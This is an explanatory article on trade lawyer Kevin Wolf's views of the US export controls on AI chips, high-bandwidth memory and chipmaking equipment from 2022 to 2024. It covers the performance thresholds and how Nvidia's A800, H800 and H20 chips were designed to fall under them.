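# Kevin Wolf on the 2023 and 2024 updates to US AI chip and equipment controls

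## Who is Kevin Wolf, and what rules were being updated?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department published rules restricting the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, along with the machines and services a Chinese factory would need to make them. The department revised the rules in October 2023, mainly to cover more AI chips, and again in December 2024, to add more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Kevin Wolf, a US trade lawyer who used to oversee such rules for the government, has commented on them since the weekend they first appeared.

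### Wolf's career and interests

Wolf has worked on export controls since 1993, according to *Kevin Wolf*, a profile by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). From 2010 to 2017 he was the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration. He worked in its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers US controls on "dual-use" exports, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Kevin Wolf Bio* (2024) describes him as a main architect of Export Control Reform, an Obama-era overhaul of the rules on defence trade. He is now a partner at the law firm Akin. When he testified in May 2024, he was also a non-resident senior fellow at CSET, a post CSET now describes in the past tense. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) lists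 him as a witness on chipmaking tools on 20 November 2025.

Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, told the commissioners that the views were his own and that he was not arguing for or against any change in the law on anyone else's behalf. He had given Congress the same assurance a year earlier. He also earns his living from companies that the rules affect. Akin's profile of him, *Kevin J. Wolf*, lists advising US semiconductor companies on complying with the regulations as part of his work. Jordan Schneider, in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, introduced him as someone who represents many of the firms that the October 2022 rule hit.

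This interest is most relevant to his argument that US-only controls shift sales to foreign competitors, because he advises the kind of firms that lose those sales. It explains less well why he defends the security case for the controls to sceptical foreign audiences, or why he keeps asking Congress for more money to enforce them. He also has a stake as a former official. He told Schneider that he had created two of the rules that extend US law to goods made abroad. Much of the China policy now depends on rules of this kind.

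### How a US export control works

On a podcast about two weeks before the October 2023 update, Wolf defined export controls as rules on "three verbs" and "four types of things". Akin's *Kevin Wolf Talks Export Controls on ITIF Podcast* quotes him giving the verbs as export, re-export and transfer. The things are physical goods, software, technology (meaning information about how to do something) and sometimes services. ITIF's *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* (2023) dates the podcast to 2 October.

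The updates changed the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Where the EAR requires a licence, the seller has to apply to BIS before shipping, and the chance of approval depends largely on the review policy attached to that control. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer and item, while under a "presumption of denial" they start by assuming they will refuse the application.

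BIS can tie the licence requirement to an item, a purpose, a recipient or a person:

- A *list-based* control names an item, usually by technical specification, and the countries for which it needs a licence.
- An *end-use* control covers items that appear on no list, if the seller knows that the buyer will put them to a stated purpose, such as making missiles.
- An *end-user* control attaches to a named recipient. The main one is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which officials often refuse.
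- A *US person* control restricts what American citizens and companies may do, even when the goods involved are foreign and otherwise uncontrolled.

Wolf calls the first three the "three legs of a stool". He told Schneider that governments fall back on the second and third when an item is so widely sold that controlling it by name would be impractical. The Entity List began in 1997 as a tool against nuclear and missile proliferation, but its use has since expanded well beyond that. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

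The US person control is the least intuitive. Schneider asked whether an American company could avoid it by having a team of foreigners do the selling. Wolf answered that arranging this would itself be prohibited. But a foreign competitor with no American staff or technology can carry on as before.

US law applies to foreign-made goods in two ways. Under the *de minimis* rule, BIS claims authority over a product made abroad if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, BIS claims authority over a product, even if it contains nothing American, when the maker used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Wolf traces the idea to 1959. BIS applied it to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020, and most of the later China rules follow that model. Such a rule could cover nearly all chips. Wolf told the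 Commission in 2024 that every semiconductor on the planet is made partly with equipment derived from covered US technology or software.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used all of these instruments at once on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. Wolf sorts the rule's aims into four targets.

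| Target in China | What BIS controlled | Main kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips above a two-part performance test, and computers containing them | List-based |
| Supercomputers | Specified items for systems of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet | End-use |
| Advanced-node chips | Any item subject to the EAR, and American help, for factories making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND storage chips of 128 layers or more | End-use and US person |
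| Chipmaking equipment | Newly listed tools (11 types, by Wolf's count), plus items used to make such equipment in China | List-based and end-use |

The test for AI chips matters most for what followed. Its first half multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. The EAR now calls the result *total processing performance*, and BIS set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers reaches it (600 × 8 = 4,800), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800). Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable, since a processor can usually process short numbers faster than long ones. Companies had to use the highest figure that the chip could reach in theory.

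The second half of the test covered how fast a chip could exchange data. This matters alongside the speed of each chip because developers train large AI models on many chips working together. BIS set the threshold at 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to volatile memory.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions. A chip with a total processing performance of 10,000 but a transfer rate of 500 gigabytes a second would have fallen outside it, even if it was useful to a Chinese laboratory. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections, so the entry did not cover them.

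For chips that met the test, BIS applied a presumption of denial on sales to China. It was more lenient towards chip factories in China whose owners are based in the United States or certain partner countries, promising to review equipment for them case by case. It also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the national supercomputing centres and the AI company SenseTime. BIS expected these changes to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. By Wolf's figures, it was then handling well over 40,000 applications and other requests annually.

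### Wolf's first reaction

Schneider recorded the interview on Sunday 9 October, two days after the rule came out, according to ChinaTalk's *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf*. Wolf was mostly complimentary. He called the rule "really quite thoughtful" and said it was tailored to high-performance computing and advanced chips, and was "not a broad decoupling agenda". BIS had deliberately avoided the older kinds of chip that go into ordinary consumer goods.

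Wolf's complaint was about procedure. Parts of the rule took effect the day BIS released it, so companies had no chance to point out unintended effects on supply chains. He found that "awkward" but understood the reason, since a long public warning would have encouraged Chinese buyers to stockpile.

Wolf welcomed the new rules, probably in part because he had asked for something like them. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) had urged the administration to have a senior official define what "national security" meant for controls on China unrelated to traditional weapons proliferation. He argued that without a definition, officials could neither know which items to control nor persuade allies to join. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described computing technologies as "force multipliers"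 and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Wolf told Schneider that this was the definition earlier administrations had never supplied. Akin Gump's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022) quotes him calling the new rules "a transformational and fundamental shift" in what national security means for export controls.

### Classical and strategic controls

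Wolf calls the two sides of this shift *classical* and *strategic*. A classical control covers an item with an identifiable link to the development, production or use of a weapon. Since the 1990s, governments have agreed on most such items in four international groups, each concerned with a class of weapons or military goods. Wolf explained in 2021 that to control missiles, experts work out which parts, software and know-how a missile needs, and the allies put those on a list. A chip hardened against radiation belongs on the list, and a component that operates at a military radar frequency might too.

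A strategic control covers items further removed from the weapon. Wolf told the Commission in 2024 that he explains this to foreign audiences by moving his arm a little further to the left at each step. He begins with the classical case, a missile and the radiation-hardened chip inside it. Next is the supercomputer on which engineers model a better missile. The supercomputer never goes into the weapon and might spend most of its time on the weather. Then come the chips that the supercomputer runs on, the AI chips needed to develop software that lets the weapon react faster, the machines that make those chips, and the parts that go into the machines. The last step is the American engineer who services the machines to keep them running.

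Each stop corresponds to a piece of the October 2022 rule. The end-use control covers the supercomputer, the 4,800 test covers the AI chips, the equipment list covers the tools, and the US person control covers the engineer. Wolf sums this up by saying that Washington now controls "the thing to make the thing to make the thing".

The controls were not entirely new. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to pursue broad strategic aims, and Washington had for decades embargoed exports to China of anything designed or modified for military use. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) said the combination was new, because the United States was acting alone, against one country, and on essentially commercial goods several stages earlier in the supply chain than usual.

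Many of the officials and company representatives Wolf meets abroad do not accept the argument. "GPUs are for games and datacenters," they tell him, or they ask what 128-layer NAND has to do with a nuclear weapon. Many suspect a plan to favour American companies. Wolf answers by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state aims to use civilian technology to modernise its forces. If that is the policy, testing each item for a weapon-specific feature will miss most of what matters. Some listeners understand the reasoning but still expect the effort to fail, because they think no ally will give up so much of the Chinese market.

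The suspicion about motive seems a weaker objection than the difficulty of deciding where controls should stop, which Wolf partly concedes. He accepts that the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled items are commercial. Each step to the left along the chain loosens the tie to a weapon and catches more civilian trade, and the chain gives no reason to stop at one point rather than the next. It can justify controlling AI chips in general, but officials cannot use it to decide whether the line belongs at 4,800 or at half that. Wolf treats the calibration of the limits as "a separate question" from whether the motive is genuine, and BIS's later revisions were largely to those limits.

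### Effective and counterproductive

Wolf judges controls by two tests. The first is whether a control is *effective*, which he defines as stopping or hindering the users of concern from getting the item "from any source". By this test, a rule that ends every American sale of a machine to China still fails if a Japanese or Dutch company supplies an equivalent. This is also why he expects US-only controls to weaken over time.

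A control is *counterproductive* when it puts American companies at a disadvantage without improving security. Lost revenue alone does not make a control counterproductive. Wolf told the Commission in 2021 that all export controls have economic consequences: "That is their point". He worries that a foreign competitor could pick up the sale, spend the income on research and eventually out-innovate or displace the American firm, while China gets the goods anyway. The effect is strong in this industry because, by the figures he gave Schneider, high-tech companies often spend 20 to 40 per cent of their income on research and development, compared with 1 to 3 per cent in the military sector.

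In his 2023 testimony, Wolf argued that uncertainty can also cause the same harm. If foreign customers cannot predict how US rules will change, they have a reason to remove even harmless American parts from their products. He did not apply this test to controls against human rights abuses or controls on items made specially for military use, which he thought should be judged by different standards.

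## What did the October 2023 rules change, and how did Wolf read them?

Nvidia got the A800 and H800 past the October 2022 test by slowing the links between chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reports that the A800, which went into production in the third quarter of 2022, was an A100 with its links held to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia had a lot to protect, since it had been expecting $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023).

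Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, judged that the modified chips performed almost identically in real AI work. They estimated shipments to China in the hundreds of thousands. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it. BIS itself concluded that chips outside the entry could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

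In July 2023 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the administration to lower the 600-gigabyte threshold (*Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi*). A lower threshold would have forced Nvidia to reduce speed further, but its designers could have designed chips below it again. BIS dropped the condition altogether. In a podcast transcript in *New Export Controls!* (Pagoda Capital News, 2023), Jordan Schneider complained that the agency should have spotted the problem ten months earlier and should have told Nvidia not to waste engineering time on chips for China.

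### The new test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the update on 17 October 2023 as two main rules, one on chips and supercomputers and the other on chipmaking equipment. Most provisions took effect a month later, whereas parts of the 2022 rule had applied immediately. BIS accepted that delays help companies comply but refused to allow long ones because of the risk of stockpiling.

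The chip rule rewrote entry 3A090 on the US control list. (Codes of this kind are called Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs.) The new entry relies on two measures:

- *Total processing performance* is still speed multiplied by bit length, but BIS now spelled out the formula: 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, then add a third) that the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting each of these as two operations.
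- *Performance density* is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, which generally means those made at about 16 nanometres or below.

Exporters have to use the speed for ordinary dense data, not the higher speed some chips reach by skipping zeros. Thea Kendler, who by then held Wolf's old job at Commerce, explained the parameters at a briefing on 6 November covered in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. According to CSET, she clarified that memory built into the logic die counts towards the area but separate memory stacks do not. Counting the stacks would have lowered the density of the chips BIS wanted to control.

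For a sale to China, the test works like this:

| Type of chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data-centre chip, 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data-centre chip, 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait |
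| Data-centre chip, 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait |
| Other chip, 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Notify BIS and wait |
| Other chip | Under 4,800 | Any | Nothing under this entry |

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a total of 5,000 and a die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6.25. Splitting it into three equal pieces gives each a total of about 1,667, far below 4,800, but each piece also has a third of the area, so the density is still 6.25 and 3A090.a still applies. The density test doesn't cover chips with a total below 1,600, so if the same chip is split into four, each piece has a total of 1,250 and falls outside the entry.

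Lowering the 4,800 limit to 1,600 for every chip would have been a simpler fix. CSET thinks officials avoided this because it would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is, since newer designs fit more computing into the same area.

The data-centre distinction protects gaming chips too. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside the entry if its total processing performance is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the seller can use a new exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which also covers the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. The seller needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception is not available for military buyers. CSET described the procedure as an expedited licence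 and said nobody outside government knew what standard officials would apply. It gave the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which a seller can export to China only after notifying BIS but can send to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without notice.

### From the A800 to the H20

The A800 had the same computing power as the A100. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), a note from a research firm that follows China, gives the A100 a density of 6.04 on a die of 826 square millimetres, which makes a total of about 4,990. Nvidia's advertised 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give 4,992. Because link speed no longer matters, that total is enough to put the A800 in 3A090.a.

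The A800's density is also above the threshold, which BIS set just below the A100's density. If Nvidia had slowed the A800 by 5 per cent, its total processing performance would have dropped to about 4,742 and its density to 5.74. That would have moved it into 3A090.b, where BIS could still object to a sale.

On a podcast published by Pagoda Capital News on 20 October, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called the new test "near perfect" at closing gaps. Four days later, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia could not get around the rules even with a completely new design, because the density limit would push it back to something like the V100, a chip from 2017. Rhodium Group was more cautious. It read the rules as a warning to chip designers not to bother with the Chinese market, but it expected companies to look for workarounds and BIS to adjust the thresholds after watching them.

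On 9 November, about three weeks after the rules came out, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia, to their surprise, already had samples of three chips right at the new limits: the H20, L20 and L2.

The H20 has a peak speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market*. Its total is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 at which one of the two lower bands begins. The other band begins at 1,600, so the H20 avoids it only if its density is under 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814, and on a die of that size the H20's density would be about 2.9.

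Nvidia seems to have kept the full-sized die. Asia Times reported that the H100 is 6.68 times faster than the H20, and that the least dense of the three new chips has 14.9 per cent of the H100's density. Since 1 ÷ 6.68 is about 15 per cent, speed and density fell by nearly the same proportion, as they would if the area had stayed the same. Patel and colleagues had ruled out padding a chip with blank silicon because the regulation accounted for it, but slowing down a full-sized die apparently worked.

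The H20 is therefore much weaker than the H800 by the measure BIS used, but it is strong in *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its memory, which BIS left out. A chip running a language model has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so slow memory can leave a fast processor idle. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in 2025 that Nvidia gave the H20 six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, where the H100 has five. That raised its bandwidth to four terabytes a second. Patel and colleagues found one of the new chips more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. On the October podcast another analyst, Doug O'Laughlin, had called the memory bandwidth restriction "the killer", but the rules contained no such restriction.

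BIS had written that China could use advanced chips to both develop and deploy AI models, but it designed the thresholds around training. The rule held up fairly well on training. Heim said the H20 was not a great training chip and that the rule was still meeting its goal for training. He wanted Washington to ban the chip anyway, because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the H20 is very good at this.

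In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay just within the export limits and still enable AI, she would control it "the very next day", as PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* reported. Nvidia sold the H20 in China throughout 2024, and the US government did not block it until April 2025.

### The five changes Wolf picked out

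In his May 2024 testimony, Wolf told the Commission that BIS had reviewed a year of experience and then made five main changes. Only one was about how powerful a chip has to be before the controls apply. He said BIS had substantially increased the types of graphics processing units (GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use) and other chips under control. He did not name the A800 or H800, and he does not appear to name them in any interview. Patel and colleagues listed both as restricted, along with several Intel and AMD products. They were surprised that Nvidia's L4 was also restricted, because they thought even China hawks did not want to restrict a chip that weak.

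The rest of Wolf's list is mostly about who gets the chips and where, including new licence requirements for the Middle East and other places from which chips might reach China. CSET counted 43 additional countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For most of these, officials apply a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

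Under the third change Wolf describes, a seller needs a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China. CSET believed this was the first time BIS had used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion. BIS was worried that Chinese companies would set up data centres abroad and train their models there. They could still rent computing from foreign cloud providers.

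BIS also added the Chinese GPU developers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in total, to the Entity List and applied a foreign direct product rule to them. The two developers rely on outside factories to make their chips, so Rhodium Group thought the listing endangered their access to manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

The last change on Wolf's list was a control on the use of Chinese-origin GPU designs. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make its chip has to send TSMC a design file. If the company used American design software and the chip would meet the limits in 3A090, it needs a US licence to send the file. Wolf counted this control as new, but it was perhaps closer to an extension. CSET explains that BIS had introduced it in 2022 for companies in China and Macau, and the update extended it to companies headquartered in any arms-embargoed country. The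 bigger practical change may have been a warning for chip factories. If a customer's design has more than 50 billion transistors and will use high-bandwidth memory, the factory now has a duty to investigate. CSET noted that factories have no technology to check a design file against the performance limits, so they depend largely on what the customer tells them.

Wolf saw these changes as a continuation of existing policy. He told the Commission that US aims had been "relatively coherent and stable" since the autumn of 2022, and that every later adjustment served the same four targets as the October 2022 rule. He seems right about the targets, but the reach of the rules grew a good deal. CSET observed that they now covered gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as the ones needed for the most advanced models.

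Wolf also said that government and industry should regularly work together to correct "inadvertent over- and under-controls". The A800 looks like a clear case of under-control and the L4 may be a case of over-control, but he did not apply the phrase to either. Peter Harrell, another witness before the Commission that month, called the repeated expansion of the rules a strength (Harrell 2024). One drawback is that every revision gives chip designers an exact new target, as happened with the H20.

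### The equipment rule

Wolf told the Commission that the October 2023 amendments left the US list of controlled tools "mostly aligned" with the Dutch and Japanese lists. Both governments had introduced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment that summer. Patel and colleagues agreed that most of the US additions matched the Dutch and Japanese controls. The additions covered various machines for depositing and etching thin layers of material, and equipment for making the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Patel and colleagues noted that some of the US wording was identical to translations of the Japanese rules.

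The main exception was lithography, the step that prints the pattern onto a silicon wafer. A chipmaker without the newest machines can print finer patterns by passing a wafer through an older machine several times, but only if the passes line up precisely. The Dutch government controlled machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nanometres or less. BIS extended the US limit to 2.4 nanometres for machines going to factories that make advanced chips. The new limit covered the 1980i, a machine made by the Dutch company ASML that TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC had used to make 7-nanometre chips.

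BIS also changed the de minimis rule to reach machines made in the Netherlands. The usual threshold is 25 per cent controlled US content, but BIS set it at zero for these machines, so any American content brought them under US controls. It exempted countries with equivalent controls of their own. ASML estimated that the new rules would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its expected shipments to China. Patel and colleagues thought it was a serious weakness that the restriction covered only advanced factories, because a company could buy the same machine for a plant making older chips and then upgrade the plant or move the machine.

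Wolf pointed out that even where Japan's and the Netherlands' lists of controlled items matched the American one, neither country had adopted controls like the American ones on end uses, named companies or what its own citizens could do. US firms therefore still faced restrictions that their competitors did not.

### Wolf's complaint about complexity

Wolf called the latest rules "among the most complex and novel export control regulations ever published", and warned that this could make them less effective. In CSET's examples, officials would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to China, or to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia, but would probably approve one for a French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. They would review an application for a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent case by case. An exporter therefore has to know the chip's specifications,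 where it is going and who ultimately owns each party to the sale.

One company commenting on the 2022 rules said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed that the rules were too complicated, but said it had simplified the chip entry and made clarity one of its aims. In the 2023 text, the entry for AI chips contained three notes, but several related entries referred readers to a fourth. In April 2024 BIS published another rule to correct "inadvertent errors" in both the chip and equipment rules.

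Wolf accepted that the rules had to be complicated to be narrow, but objected that funding for BIS to explain them and train exporters had not kept up. He said the details had to be easy to understand for "muggles", the Harry Potter word for people without magic. Cinelli (2024), who also testified to the Commission that month, used the chip rules as a case study of how export regulations burden companies and the government.

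A company that misunderstands the rules may sell something it should not, which makes the rules less effective in Wolf's sense. It may also refuse legal sales to be safe, as the commenter on the 2022 version warned. If a foreign competitor then takes the order, the rules become what Wolf calls counterproductive.

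## What did the December 2024 rules add, and what has Wolf said about controls on chipmaking tools?

The October 2023 rules put no limit on memory. Nvidia took advantage of this in the H20, and Chinese chip designers could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea and attach it to their own processors. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those purchases. It also tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and claimed authority over many more tools made abroad.

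### Why memory limits AI chips

An HBM stack is several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, joined by tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It sits beside the processor, which leaves room for far more data channels than ordinary memory has.

Suppose a language model's parameters take up 80 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each word. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 50 words a second for one user. If the memory delivers 1,000, the chip can produce at most 12 or 13, even with a faster processor. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading of the parameters, but memory speed still limits the chip's output.

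SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97 per cent of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend line, but depended on foreign suppliers for the memory. It was buying from these firms, mostly from Samsung, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

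### The memory control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the entry for AI chips as a new paragraph, 3A090.c. The limit is a *memory bandwidth density* of 2, measured as the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. The agency noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit.

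A seller needs a licence to ship memory above the limit to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Officials apply a presumption of denial unless the buyer and its parent company are headquartered outside those countries. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries face the same restriction. Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule to cover them too.

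The memory in Nvidia's H20 shows how hard the limit is to avoid. Its six HBM3 stacks together deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, or roughly 667 each. To lower the density to 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, Samsung or SK Hynix would have to spread each stack over about 333 square millimetres. Six stacks of that size would cover 2,000 square millimetres, nearly two and a half times the area of the H100's processor die. Cutting the stacks in half would not help, because halving both bandwidth and area leaves the density unchanged. BIS chose to limit density rather than bandwidth alone for this reason, as it had for processors in 2023.

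BIS left a narrow route for older memory, called Licence Exception HBM. A company headquartered in the United States or a close partner country can ship stacks with a density below 3.3 without a licence, under these conditions:

- The buyer must be the company that designed the finished chip, and distributors cannot take part.
- The stacks must go straight to the factory that will package them with the processor.
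- The finished chip must normally stay below the limits for AI chips.
- If the packaging factory does not belong to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent halts further shipments until the seller resolves it.

CSIS says the countrywide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) begins at a memory bandwidth density of 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. The legal limit is 2, but 3.3 is closer to the point where sales become practically impossible. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep allowing sales of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, under strict checks.

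These controls do not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if processing is the combined chip's main function. BIS judges that product by the processor's performance. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China with six HBM3 stacks inside, while Huawei could not legally buy one such stack for an Ascend chip. The distinction makes sense as a way to slow Chinese chipmaking, which was BIS's stated reason, but less sense as a way to limit the computing available to Chinese AI companies. CSIS expected the rule to help Nvidia against its Chinese competitors.

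The exclusion for packaged memory also gave companies a way to evade the controls. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung memory stacks to very simple processors so that customers in China could remove them. SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' revenues, which had returned to normal, that this had since stopped.

### Stockpiling before the deadline

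Chinese buyers had months of warning before BIS restricted HBM. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to do so, and by early August Chinese companies were building up large stocks, according to CSIS. When BIS published the rule in December, it gave sellers until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions.

According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million stacks from Samsung, and Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the month between publication and the deadline. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, or about 1.1 million if 30 per cent of the packaged chips are faulty, as AI Frontiers assumes when it estimates China's own production. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the 600,000 or so AI chips that it expected Chinese-made memory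 to support in 2026.

On these figures, more than half the stockpile arrived after BIS had announced the rule. In 2023, BIS had cited the risk of such stockpiling as a reason to keep delays short.

### New controls on tools

A stockpile of HBM eventually runs out, so the controls also depend on whether Chinese factories can make their own. Morrison Foerster (2024), a law firm, counted new or revised controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The equipment includes machines for etching the holes that become through-silicon vias. BIS restricted those that can quickly and evenly cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, because it believes makers of older chips don't need them. Other additions make it harder to print fine patterns in several passes, the method SMIC relies on for its 7-nanometre chips.

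BIS also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition covered chips with features spaced 18 nanometres apart or less. It missed HBM because factories could fit in much more memory without reducing that spacing, by using a more compact cell or stacking layers. DRAM now counts as advanced if each memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

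In a companion rule, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The end-use controls should already have covered many of these companies' activities, but those controls work only if the exporter knows what the buyer is doing. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had bought American equipment through shell companies. SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering tools for 28-nanometre production and using them at 7 nanometres.

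BIS responded with eight new "red flags", warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before going ahead. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a factory physically connected to a building that makes advanced ones. The red flags partly address the loophole for older plants in the October 2023 equipment rule.

CXMT, the Chinese memory maker best placed to produce HBM, was not among the 140. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing it. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45 per cent of its revenue from China. BIS did list another memory company, XMC, but created an exception that lets it keep buying equipment for older chips. The exception requires notice to BIS 45 days before each shipment and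 annual checks on how XMC uses the tools. CSIS considered the exception risky because XMC was reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM.

### Tools made outside the United States

The two new foreign direct product rules extend the equipment controls to tools made abroad. One covers certain advanced tools sent to anywhere in China. The other covers a longer list of tools, but only when the deal involves an organisation marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS marked 16 organisations this way, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

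Both rules apply to a tool because of the chips inside it. An etching machine that a South Korean company designs and builds without any American parts still needs a chip to control it, and the factory that made the chip almost certainly used some American equipment. Under the new rules, that chip is enough for BIS to claim authority over the whole machine if the machine is one of the listed types and is going to a restricted destination or buyer. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with American equipment. CSIS thought this approach could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool made anywhere in the world.

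Such a broad claim is useful against companies that move production to avoid US law. CSIS found that American toolmakers had greatly expanded manufacturing abroad over the previous five years to keep supplying China. The new rules would cover a machine that an American firm builds in Malaysia and sells to China through a local distributor.

The rules do not cover everything that ASML ships from the Netherlands, because BIS exempted tools exported from 33 listed countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and most of the EU, if the exporter is not Chinese-owned. For advanced tools going to China generally, a country outside the list can also qualify for an exemption if it adopts "equivalent" controls, meaning it puts the item on its own control list and reviews licence applications in the same way.

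South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that some listed allies make no chipmaking tools, so the exemption is largely symbolic for them. Officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to join the Dutch and Japanese arrangement. CSIS thought South Korea might prefer to leave the restriction to the United States because that would carry less risk of Chinese retaliation.

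In his May 2024 testimony, Wolf recommended offering allies lower trade barriers and better market access if they joined a coordinated system. In the December rules, BIS instead offered relief from a restriction it had just created, which is a more coercive incentive. Nothing indicates that Wolf's proposal influenced the rules.

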